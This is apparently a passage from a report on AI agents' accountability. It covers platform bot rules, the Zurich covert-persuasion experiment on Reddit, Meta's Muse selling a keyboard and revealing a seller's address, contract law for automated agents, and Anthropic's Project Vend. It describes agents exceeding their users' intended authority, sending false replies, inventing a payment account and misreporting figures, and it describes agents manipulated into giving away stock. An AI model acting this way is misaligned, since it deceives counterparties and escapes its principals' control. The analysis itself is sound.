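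Reddit has had useful bots for most of its existence, and it leaves much of the decision about what to allow to the volunteers who moderate each community. Some of them ban AI-written comments altogether. In March 2026 the company's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that permitted automated accounts would be labelled, and that accounts that behave suspiciously would have to confirm that there is a human behind them. Reddit wants to keep its users anonymous, so the check is not meant to identify that person and does not help anyone trace an operator.

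Bluesky's guidance for developers mostly aims to stop bots from bothering people. A bot may like, repost or reply to somebody only if that person has tagged it first, and Bluesky may take down bots that ignore this. If Ada started replying to strangers who mentioned posters without tagging it, it would break the rule even if its profile clearly identified it as an AI. Bluesky also lets outside groups run their own labelling services, which users can subscribe to. A group could label accounts that it believes to be agents, but only its subscribers would see the labels.

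GitHub has the clearest rule on responsibility. Its terms prohibit accounts registered by bots but allow a "machine account" if a human sets it up, accepts the terms and gives a valid email address. Several people may direct the machine, but the account's owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". A person may have one free machine account in addition to a personal one. MJ Rathbun's account probably complied with these rules if its operator completed the sign-up by hand. GitHub doesn't require the profile to name the owner.

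GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot, shows that a closer link is practical. When a developer assigns it a task, it signs its changes as Copilot and lists the developer as co-author. Since February 2026, GitHub has also let maintainers turn off pull requests or limit them to people they already work with. Both settings keep out unknown agents, but also unknown human beginners, whom Shambaugh had been trying to attract.

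Wikipedia has the strictest rules. On the English edition, a bot's operator must describe its task to a group of experienced editors, who usually require a trial run before they approve it. The bot's user page must identify the operator's account, and the operator must answer complaints about the bot's edits. Administrators can block an unapproved bot on sight. In 2025, the editors also adopted a guideline against using language models to write articles from scratch, and allowed quick deletion of pages that show signs of unreviewed machine text, such as references to nonexistent works.

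Wikipedia does not require legal names either, but an operator there usually has a pseudonymous account with years of edits. Unlike with a throwaway X account, other editors can question the operator about past edits, and the operator would not want to lose the account.

| Platform | May an agent have an account? | Who is responsible | How the platform checks | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
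| Moltbook | Yes, and only agents may post | The owner, since March 2026 | Claim through X; arithmetic puzzles | Suspension |
| Instagram | Yes, with a label if it features an AI-generated person | The account holder | Self-declaration and detection | Loss of recommendations |
| X | Yes, if it discloses that it is a bot and who runs it | The account holder | Self-declaration; automatic labels on posts in testing | Suspension; loss of interface access |
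| Reddit | Yes, where the community allows it | The account holder | Behavioural signals, human checks, volunteer moderators | Removal of posts; ban |
| Bluesky | Yes, if it replies only to people who tag it | The account holder | Reports and moderation | Takedown |
| GitHub | Yes, if a human sets it up | The human owner | Email confirmation and reports | Suspension |
| Wikipedia | Yes, after approval of its task | The operator, whose account the bot's page names | Review and trial in advance | Block; reversal of edits |

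### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers gives some idea of how well such rules work against people who decide to ignore them. It took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit community with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view changes awards the successful comment a "delta". The community prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

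From November 2024 to March 2025 the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. They generated the comments in three ways. In the first, a model was given only the post it was answering. In the second, it was also given guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from that person's Reddit history. In the third, the researchers trained a model on comments that had previously won deltas.

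Some comments claimed personal experience that a program could not have had. One account posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

In the researchers' draft, the personalised comments received a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. These numbers probably overstate the models' advantage, because the human figure came from the community's ordinary traffic rather than a randomly assigned group and so included people who put little effort into their replies. A delta also records only what a poster said at the time, not a lasting change of mind. The small gap between the personalised and generic comments suggests that profiling the users added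 little.

According to the draft, no user raised the suspicion that AI wrote the comments. Reddit's automatic systems caught some of the accounts, but others stayed active for months. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them in March 2025, after collecting the data.

The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so the agents were not acting alone. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. The university's ethics commission had given the researchers non-binding advice beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

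The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university at first declined to block publication, saying that doing so would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. An outcry followed when the moderators told the community about the experiment in late April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was sending formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter review of such studies.

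The complaint had an effect because the moderators could take it to an institution that had authority over the researchers and a reputation to protect. They could do that only because the researchers came forward. If MJ Rathbun's operator had run the same experiment, some accounts would have been banned, but the moderators would have had no identifiable person to hold responsible.

### Do labels burden only the honest?

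The Zurich accounts illustrate a general objection to labels, that they burden honest operators while dishonest ones carry on as before. Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label is a step* raised this objection to the voluntary version of Instagram's label, arguing that creators who admit to using AI may lose income or their followers' trust, so some will inevitably keep quiet.

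Many operators do not disclose that their accounts are AI-generated. Indicator examined half a dozen AI-generated influencers, with a combined following of roughly a million on Instagram, who posted fake photographs with celebrities to attract an audience. Most of the accounts did not disclose that they were synthetic, and nearly all were connected to pages selling explicit content. Net Influencer cites a WIRED investigation of more than two dozen apparently AI-generated men promoting a dating app, and New York Times reporting on hundreds of invented doctors and healers. These operators make money from the impression that a real person is speaking, so they have the most to lose from labeling their accounts.

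Instagram has tried to change the incentives by saying that adding the label will not reduce a profile's distribution, while leaving it off can. That is better than a voluntary label, but the promise covers only Instagram's own ranking. Viewers can still scroll past labeled posts, and the 2019 experiment with sales calls suggests that some customers will. The penalty is also limited to recommendations, so an account that finds customers through direct messages, as some of those promoting the dating app reportedly did, can keep messaging them.

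All this depends on Instagram finding the AI accounts that don't declare themselves. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all ask operators to apply the platforms' AI labels. If detection misses most of the operators who refuse, those who comply will still be at a disadvantage.

X's November test is a more direct answer, because automatic labels apply to everyone whether or not they cooperate. The burden then falls on people whose posts are wrongly labelled. Hutchinson warns that false positives could annoy creators, and viewers may be less willing to share a labelled post. Even a good detector would produce many false positives on a large network. If one post in ten came from AI and the detector caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, a third of its labels would be wrong. X's decision to give reasons and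 allow disputes is sensible, though a person mistaken for a machine would still have to file the objection.

A disclosure rule makes an agent account easier to remove once somebody finds it, even if the rule does nothing to help find it. The objection is right about what labels can do alone, but it overlooks this benefit to moderators. Because r/changemyview had such a rule, its moderators had to show only that the Zurich comments were AI-written and undisclosed, not that each one was harmful or deceptive.

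Removing an account does little if the operator can open another the same day. Wikipedia's approval process and GitHub's new limits on pull requests do more against covert operators because they make newcomers earn access first. Such requirements would be a heavy burden on a general social network, where most newcomers are human and many have good reasons not to give their names. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents post freely but require a verified owner, known to the platform but not necessarily to the public, before an account can send unsolicited messages or post faster than any human could. The owner would keep their privacy until someone had a serious complaint, when the platform could give their name to a court.

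## When an agent agrees a sale: authority and contract

A platform that knows who owns an account can tell whose agent it is dealing with, but not what the agent is allowed to promise. In September 2026 Muse, Meta's personal agent, agreed to sell a keyboard belonging to Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology. Muse wrote from Robb's Facebook account, so it was clear whom it was acting for. Robb and Meta disagreed about whether he had permitted the deal. A court would also have had to decide whether the deal bound him even if he had not.

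### The keyboard sale

Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, and one of its advertised uses is answering messages on Facebook Marketplace, where people sell second-hand goods. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) cites a report of 3 million downloads in its first week. Robb was curious whether Muse could spare him some haggling, and told Fortune that he went into it "like a guinea pig" (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

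The keyboard was a Logitech MX Keys Mini. Robb listed it at C$15, according to 华尔街见闻's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, a Chinese account based on his screenshots. On 26 September a buyer offered less, and Muse accepted what Robb later called "a lowball price". When the buyer asked for Robb's address, Muse gave it to him. Messages from Robb's account said the item was for pickup only, and the buyer said he would try to come between 8 and 10 that evening.

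The buyer drove for half an hour and reached the building at about 9:15. Robb was out and did not know anyone was coming. The buyer sent several messages, and at 9:27 he got an automatic reply from Robb's account: "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating. These times come from the summary Muse gave Robb late that night, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. The Guardian reviewed messages and found that the buyer waited about 20 minutes, which is consistent with these times.

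The buyer then received a message apologizing and offering to try another day. According to Constantin, Muse told Robb that it had sent the message itself, whereas 华尔街见闻 attributes it to Robb. The buyer could not have known who wrote it, because both would have used the same account. He replied that he would consider the keyboard only if Robb brought it to him. The two men later made amends.

### What Robb allowed and what he disputes

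Robb accepts that he gave Muse quite a lot of permission. He asked it to handle inquiries, entered his building's address as the pickup location, and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse send replies without prompting him each time. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he later reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address.

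He disputes that any of this meant a buyer could come to his home. He thought Muse would ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit, and he says it did not ask him about the sale until the buyer had turned up.

In Meta's first response, David Singleton of its Superintelligence Labs wrote that when the company had looked into similar reports, it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that this did not establish what had happened to Robb. After the review, Singleton said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls".

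Both men may be right. The software probably stayed within the setting, and the setting allowed more than Robb understood. But Singleton's finding is about privacy, so it explains the address better than the price. A person can let an assistant reply to every message and still expect to set the price.

Meta's design gave Robb some reason to expect another prompt. PPC Land describes Muse as asking before it sends an email or spends money, but Muse needed no further approval to sell a C$15 keyboard and tell a stranger where Robb lived.

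Robb says Meta intends to make the Marketplace prompt clearer. Clearer wording would help, but separate permissions would help more, since a seller may be willing to let an agent confirm that an item is available but not to let it name a price or a meeting place. Robb has since told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. The published accounts don't show whether Muse enforces that instruction as a hard limit or only passes it to the model as more text.

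The review also depended on Meta and Robb both being able to see the same activity. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a "Confidential VM", planned for later in the year, that will encrypt a user's data and conversations with a key that only the user holds. This is good for privacy, but in a dispute only the user could open the agent's full record, much as with the transcripts on an OpenClaw operator's disk.

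### Actual and apparent authority

The law has long dealt with agents, people who make contracts for others. The person an agent acts for is the principal, who must honour any contract the agent had authority to make.

Actual authority is the authority the principal has given, as a sensible agent would understand it. It includes whatever the job normally requires, even if the principal didn't spell it out. If Robb had asked a friend to "handle inquiries" about the keyboard and told him where buyers could collect it, the friend could reasonably have answered questions and perhaps agreed a sale at C$15. His authority to accept less would have been more doubtful. He would surely have checked that Robb would be home before arranging a collection.

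Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the outsider to believe. A shop that puts somebody behind the till gives customers good reason to think this person can sell the stock, and it can't get out of a sale by producing a private memo forbidding it. The impression has to come from the principal, because otherwise any impostor could create authority by claiming to have it.

This doctrine fits the keyboard sale awkwardly because the buyer thought he was talking to Robb, so he was not relying on an agent's apparent powers. A court would more likely reason that Robb had let Muse's messages go out as his own, and could not disown them to a buyer who had no way of telling the difference.

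Ada's customers are in a different position because Ada writes under its own name. A customer who has read on Ada's profile that only the illustrator can approve discounts above 10% cannot rely on Ada's promise of half price. If the profile lists no limits, customers may assume that Ada can do what people in charge of shops usually do, because the illustrator has put it in charge of one.

The orthodox view, however, is that neither Ada nor Muse is an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, because only a person can be a principal or an agent. On this view, the acceptance the buyer received was Robb's own, sent with a complicated tool. Whether Muse had "authority" is then irrelevant, and Robb needs another reason why the message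 should not bind him.

### Statutes on automated contracts

Legislators adopted the tool view more than 25 years ago, when the programs involved were mostly ordering systems and websites. They mainly worried that a court might refuse to enforce a contract because no human had looked at it. *Spirits in the Material World*, a Canadian law article about early software agents, lists the difficulties: only legal persons can contract, a contracting party needs legal capacity, and the two sides must have reached agreement, which is hard to establish if one of them didn't know the deal was being made.

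Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and a human can also form one. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The official comment to the act calls an electronic agent a tool and says that whoever employs it is generally responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. The comment also recognizes that programs might come to act autonomously, and not just automatically, within the useful life of the act, which has arguably happened. Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

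Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act does not explain when an action is attributable, leaving that difficult question to other law.

Robb lives in Toronto, so the law that applies to the sale of his keyboard is probably Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000*. It defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates an act or responds to one without an individual's review at the time, which describes Muse well. Under section 20, an individual and an electronic agent can form a contract. Section 21 lets an individual get out of a transaction after making a serious error, if the other side's program gave no chance to correct it and the individual reports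 the error promptly. This protects people who deal with somebody else's software, so a buyer who typed C$150 instead of C$15 might be able to use it, but Robb could not, because his own software made the deal.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the newest text, its Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The guide published with it describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality (UNCITRAL, 2025). Kern notes that UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce did not address autonomous actions by AI. The model law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, whose output can vary even when the input does not.

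Under Article 7, an action is attributed by any procedure the parties agreed on, which could be in the rules of a platform both have accepted. Facebook could therefore settle much of this for Marketplace with a rule about agents' messages. Without such a procedure, an action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Meta controls much of what Muse can do, but Robb switched it on, chose the permission and would have received the money, so the action seems to be his. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this.

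Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the user a possible defence. The other side may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

### Was there a contract, and could Robb withdraw?

A Marketplace listing is normally an invitation to make offers. If so, the buyer's lower figure was the offer and Muse's reply was the acceptance. A contract for a used keyboard needs no formalities. Erdle (2001) explains that Canadian contracts can be oral or arise from conduct unless a statute requires more. Ontario has repealed the writing requirement in its Sale of Goods Act, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

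An automated reply is not always an acceptance. In *Corinthian Pharmaceutical Systems v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989), a US court held that a tracking number from an automated telephone line only acknowledged the customer's order, so the customer could not insist on the old price after an increase. Muse's messages went further than an acknowledgement because they settled the price, the place and a two-hour pickup window.

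There was probably a contract at the lower price, because courts ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the messages, and this exchange reads like a concluded sale. The best argument against a contract is that people on Marketplace don't take these exchanges very seriously. Buyers often fail to appear, sellers hand the item to whoever comes first, and this buyer said only that he would try to come. He might also have wanted to inspect the keyboard before committing. A judge who knew the habits of Marketplace could decide that there was no contract.

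If so, Robb could not simply withdraw. He could have turned down the offer before Muse accepted it, but he only heard about the deal afterwards. He would have needed a legal ground for undoing the agreement, and the obvious one is mistake. The law generally releases a party who was mistaken about the terms if the other side knew this and took advantage of it. Robb's mistake was about what his software would do, and the buyer did not know that software was involved. The low price would not have alerted the buyer either, because haggling is normal on the site.

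Article 8 would not help Robb, for the same reason. He could argue that he did not reasonably expect a sale without another prompt, though Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate. But nothing suggested to the buyer that Robb was unaware of his own messages. The answer might change if Muse had disclosed that it was an AI, as laws increasingly require. A buyer who knows he is bargaining with a program has more reason to question an unusually generous acceptance, especially one he talked the program into.

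Neither side held the other to the deal. The apology included an offer of another day, and the buyer replied that he would not make the trip again. A court would probably treat that as both sides abandoning the contract, although the buyer might still have had a claim for his lost evening.

### The wasted trip

A seller who agrees to hand something over between 8 and 10 and is not there has broken the contract. Damages usually equal the value of the lost bargain. If Muse had agreed to C$10 and a similar used keyboard cost C$40 elsewhere, the buyer could claim C$30. He could claim the cost of driving to Robb's building instead, but not both, because he would have paid for the drive even if the sale had gone through. Courts seldom award damages for annoyance over an ordinary sale, and starting a case in Ontario's Small Claims Court costs about C$100, so suing over this keyboard would not be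 worthwhile.

The reply "Yep I'm here!" was false, which raises a separate claim for a false statement. But the buyer had already been at the building for 12 minutes when he received it, so it cannot have caused his half-hour drive. At most it kept him waiting for the 11 minutes before he left. Fraud would also be hard to establish, because it requires somebody who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was, and Robb did not know the reply existed.

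Carelessness is a more promising basis, and the leading example also comes from Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. A chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, but Air Canada refused. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

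British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. It read the airline's defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

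Newspapers have overstated the significance of *Moffatt*. The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court, and Air Canada produced little evidence, omitting even the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract on its behalf. The case also concerned a company giving a consumer information about its own product, and a court might expect less care from a man selling one keyboard.

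Still, the reasoning would apply easily to Ada. If Ada told a customer she could return a poster within 30 days, but the shop's written policy allowed no returns, the illustrator could hardly blame Ada or expect the customer to check every reply against the policy. In Robb's case, a court could say that if he lets a program answer for him, he should at least stop it from saying where he is. The buyer would then win compensation for the 11 minutes spent waiting outside an apartment building.

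Robb might have his own claim against Meta. UNCITRAL's rules do not cover such claims, because they apply only between the parties to the sale and not to the company that supplies the software. Robb would have to show that the permission prompt was misleading or that Meta had not designed it with reasonable care, and Meta's terms of service might limit what he could recover. Singleton's finding would not be enough to defeat the claim, since a system can follow its settings correctly and still describe them badly.

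### Whose knowledge counts

The defence of mistake depends on what the other side knew, which makes it hard to apply when the other side was a program. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and a trading company called B2C2 used a program to quote prices on it. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its own trading program off from outside market data, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and began buying ether for them at the best available price. The remaining offers were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin for one ether, some 250 times the market rate. B2C2 had set that price as a fallback for when its program lacked data. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether,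 and Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

B2C2 sued, and Quoine replied that the trades were void because the customers would never knowingly have paid such a price. All the programs had worked as written, and no human knew about the trades as they happened. The court therefore considered what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or expected when he wrote the program, and anything he learned before the trades. He had wanted to protect his company if data ran out, not to exploit anyone's mistake. The court held by four votes to one that Quoine had broken its contract. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades, which is close to Robb's difficulty.

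Jonathan Mance dissented. He argued that the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he was sure that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

The majority's test suits deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Somebody decided in advance what such a program would do, so it makes sense to ask what that person had in mind. The judges did not need to decide how to treat a program that works out its own response. The professional traders in the case had also agreed that completed trades were irreversible.

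The test is hard to apply to Muse, because Meta's engineers did not have Robb's keyboard in mind when they built the system, and Robb was not present. Suppose the buyer had also used an agent, and Robb's agent had mistakenly offered a C$150 keyboard for C$15. The buyer's agent writes in its log, "The seller has made an error; accept before it is corrected." A human buyer who thought this would lose the sale. If only the programmer's knowledge counts, the buyer might keep the keyboard, because no person knew about the error until afterwards.

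UNCITRAL considered a separate rule on states of mind while preparing the model law, but left it out of the final text. Mance's question would deal with the log quite well, and the answer would be the same if the log had not survived. It lets courts undo trades because they look odd in hindsight, which presumably worried the majority, but it seems the better test for agents that read and write ordinary language.

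### Should the law treat AI agents as agents?

Some scholars think the tool view is outdated. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argue that courts could apply the law of agency to sophisticated programs, so that a program would bind its user only within the authority it had or appeared to have. Courts could do this without giving the program all the rights of a person.

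| Issue | Software as a tool | Software as an agent in law |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of an offer | The user's own act | The agent's act, which binds the user if the agent had authority |
| A deal beyond the user's instructions | Binds the user, unless mistake or a similar rule applies | Does not bind the user, unless the agent appeared to have authority |
| Knowledge of the other side's error | What the user or programmer knew | Generally also what the agent learned while doing its job |
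| A deal that falls through for lack of authority | The other side may sue the user for carelessness | The other side may also sue the agent, which has no money |

For most sales, the choice between the two approaches matters less than it appears from the table. Robb would probably lose under both, because he let Muse speak from his account and the buyer had no sign of any limit on what Muse could agree to. A customer who tricked Ada into a 90% discount despite a notice on Ada's profile would probably also lose under both. The reason would be lack of authority under one approach, and mistake or a rule like Article 8 under the other.

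Even the case that seems to favour the agency approach most is doubtful support for it. Suppose Robb had connected Muse only to his calendar, and it had somehow got into Marketplace and sold his sofa. Under the agency approach, he could argue that he had given it no authority to sell anything. But he could also dispute the sale under the tool view, because UNCITRAL's rule attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", and he was not using it to sell furniture. The buyer, who saw only a message from Robb's account, would have the same complaint under either approach.

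The agency approach also protects buyers less well when the agent is an AI. A person who falsely claims authority to act for someone else usually has to compensate the outsider who believed him. Muse has no assets, so the buyer would lose that protection whenever a court found that Muse had exceeded its powers. The tool view avoids this by holding the user responsible first, since the user could have chosen narrower permissions and stood to keep the money. This can be harsh on users who misread a settings screen, but the buyer never saw the screen, and Robb at least has a company he can complain to.

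For now it seems better to keep the tool view and make the limits of an agent's power easier to see. Businesses can do much of this by agreement. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for this with UNCITRAL, although these would not cover a private seller like Robb. Payment companies are developing signed records of what an agent may spend, and a seller's agent could carry a similar record of the lowest price it may accept. A buyer's software could check that record before anyone travelled.

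The one part of agency law worth borrowing soon is the rule that a human agent's knowledge counts as the principal's. If an AI agent's log shows that the other side has made a mistake, courts could treat the user as knowing about it without deciding that the agent is more than a tool. Courts already hold users to commitments made through their software, so it would be strange to let those users disclaim knowledge of what the software recorded.

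## Agents that run businesses and the rules of marketplaces

Robb and his buyer could both back out of a single bungled sale of a second-hand keyboard. An agent that runs a shop makes promises like Muse's many times a day, and the shop also needs premises, stock, a bank account and perhaps staff. Since 2025, a few companies have publicly tried having agents run shops.

### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Most of the customers worked for Anthropic. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius was not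 told this. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, so the agent could not commit the shop to an outside supplier.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers but made little of the shop's chances to earn money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without researching them, and it gave discount codes to people who argued for them. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800, a loss the companies behind the experiment could easily afford.

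Some of Claudius's errors could also have cost customers money. For a time it told people to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. In a real shop, a customer who followed that instruction should probably not have to pay twice, because the seller made the mistake. On 1 April 2025 Claudius also promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's employees knew it was a program, but a stranger might have waited for the delivery.

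Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools, a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering, and it had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius still had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to make every purchase.

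Anthropic credits the checking procedures more than Claudius's new manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It was also unreliable with figures. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, when the correct figure is $12,350.80. An error of $63.55 hardly matters in an internal message, but errors like this are more serious in the figures behind a tax return, which somebody has to sign.

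The agents also came close to breaking the law. An employee asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash was enthusiastic and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the actual price later. It cancelled the plan when another employee mentioned the Onion Futures Act of 1958. Anthropic writes that the act bans such contracts, but the act's text is about contracts made under the rules of a commodity exchange, so it may not apply to a private deal on Slack, though other commodity laws might. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $16.50. In both cases, a human noticed the problem before anyone acted on the agents' plans.

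Anthropic and Andon Labs then put a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. People quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Reporters talked it into giving away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the newspaper put the losses at more than $1,000.

### Andon Market

For its next project, Andon Labs opened Andon Market in April 2026, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna. The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the lease and then gave Luna its instructions, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Blooloop reports that the lease is for three years and that Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. When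 Axios visited for *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), a human store lead, Felix Johnson, was greeting customers and restocking shelves.

Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports Luna's best-known mistake. Andon Labs bears the loss, because it owes the rent and pays the suppliers whether or not the candles sell.

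Andon Market's website calls the business "AI-owned" and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner", but Luna is an AI agent and cannot own anything. Luna also cannot owe a refund, so a customer who took the signature literally would complain to the wrong party.

By June, according to Fortune, Andon Labs was using teams of agents to run stores and cafés. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and the agents under it handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, interviewed by phone and made the offer. Petersson describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but Andon Labs formally employs the staff and has built in protections for them.

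### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal made far more money than any of these shops, without a lease or employees. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist in New Zealand, launched it on X in June 2024. It was a version of Meta's Llama model he had trained further on strange conversations between chatbots. It posted jokes, obscenities and prophecies about a religion based on an old internet shock image. Ayrey has described it as only partly autonomous, because he reviewed its posts, at least early on. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it a $50,000 grant in bitcoin.

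In October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, based on the joke religion. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and followers bought it and sent some to a wallet associated with the bot. Within about five weeks all the GOAT in existence was worth more than $1 billion on paper, but the price later fell by more than 90%. Also in October, attackers took over Ayrey's own X account and used it to promote another coin, which crashed soon afterwards.

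The agent supplied the posts and Ayrey controlled the wallet, which he said he would hold for the bot's benefit. He later began setting up a non-profit to look after it. People who bought near the top lost most of their money. They had little hope of recovering it, because the coin's creator was anonymous and Ayrey had neither issued the coin nor sold it to them. In February 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that such "memecoins" are generally not securities, so buyers also lack the disclosures a company must make when it sells shares.

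### What falls on the person who signs

A human or a company has to sign when the law or a business partner requires a legal person, such as a tenant the landlord can sue or a taxpayer registered with the tax office. Andon Labs was therefore identifiable from the day Andon Market opened, no matter how many decisions it left to Luna. The GOAT coin needed no signature, because software can create a token and a wallet without proof of identity. Whether an agent's business has an accountable owner seems to depend less on the agent's independence than on what the business needs from institutions that check identities.

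Whoever signs takes on duties they cannot hand to the agent. In California, the retailer owes sales tax to the state even if its agent left it out of the price. A marketplace such as Etsy usually collects the tax on the sales it handles, but Ada's illustrator would still owe income tax on the profit.

The seller also owes the refunds. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, and they can have up to a year longer if the seller didn't tell them about this right. If Ada left this information out of its order confirmations, the illustrator could face months of returns. The right doesn't cover custom-made goods, which might include a poster drawn to a customer's specifications.

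Product safety is riskier, because an agent that orders from abroad can make its operator an importer, and US law treats an importer of consumer products as their manufacturer. A seller must also tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of receiving information that reasonably suggests a serious hazard. Under the commission's rules, the 24 hours begin when an official or employee who can appreciate the report receives it. The rules do not mention software, so if a customer wrote to Luna that a candle had flared up and burned a table, Andon Labs could argue that no such person had received the complaint. Relying on this argument would be unwise, because the rules also treat a firm as knowing what it would have known if it had taken reasonable care.

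As an employer, Andon Labs has to pay the minimum wage, withhold payroll taxes and insure workers against injury, whatever Luna offers in an interview. The company would also be liable if Luna's screening unlawfully disadvantaged applicants of one race or age. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

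### Checking who the seller is

Most small sellers open an account on a marketplace, and the law increasingly requires the marketplace to find out who they are. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has required this since June 2023 for "high-volume" sellers, meaning those who have made at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer products and at least $5,000 in revenue on one marketplace during any 12 consecutive months of the past two years. Only sales paid for through the marketplace count.

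If Ada's posters cost $25, the 200th sale would meet both conditions at the same time. The marketplace would then have ten days to collect the illustrator's name, bank details, tax number, email address and phone number, and ten more to verify them. It would have to suspend a seller who did not cooperate. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the act, with penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

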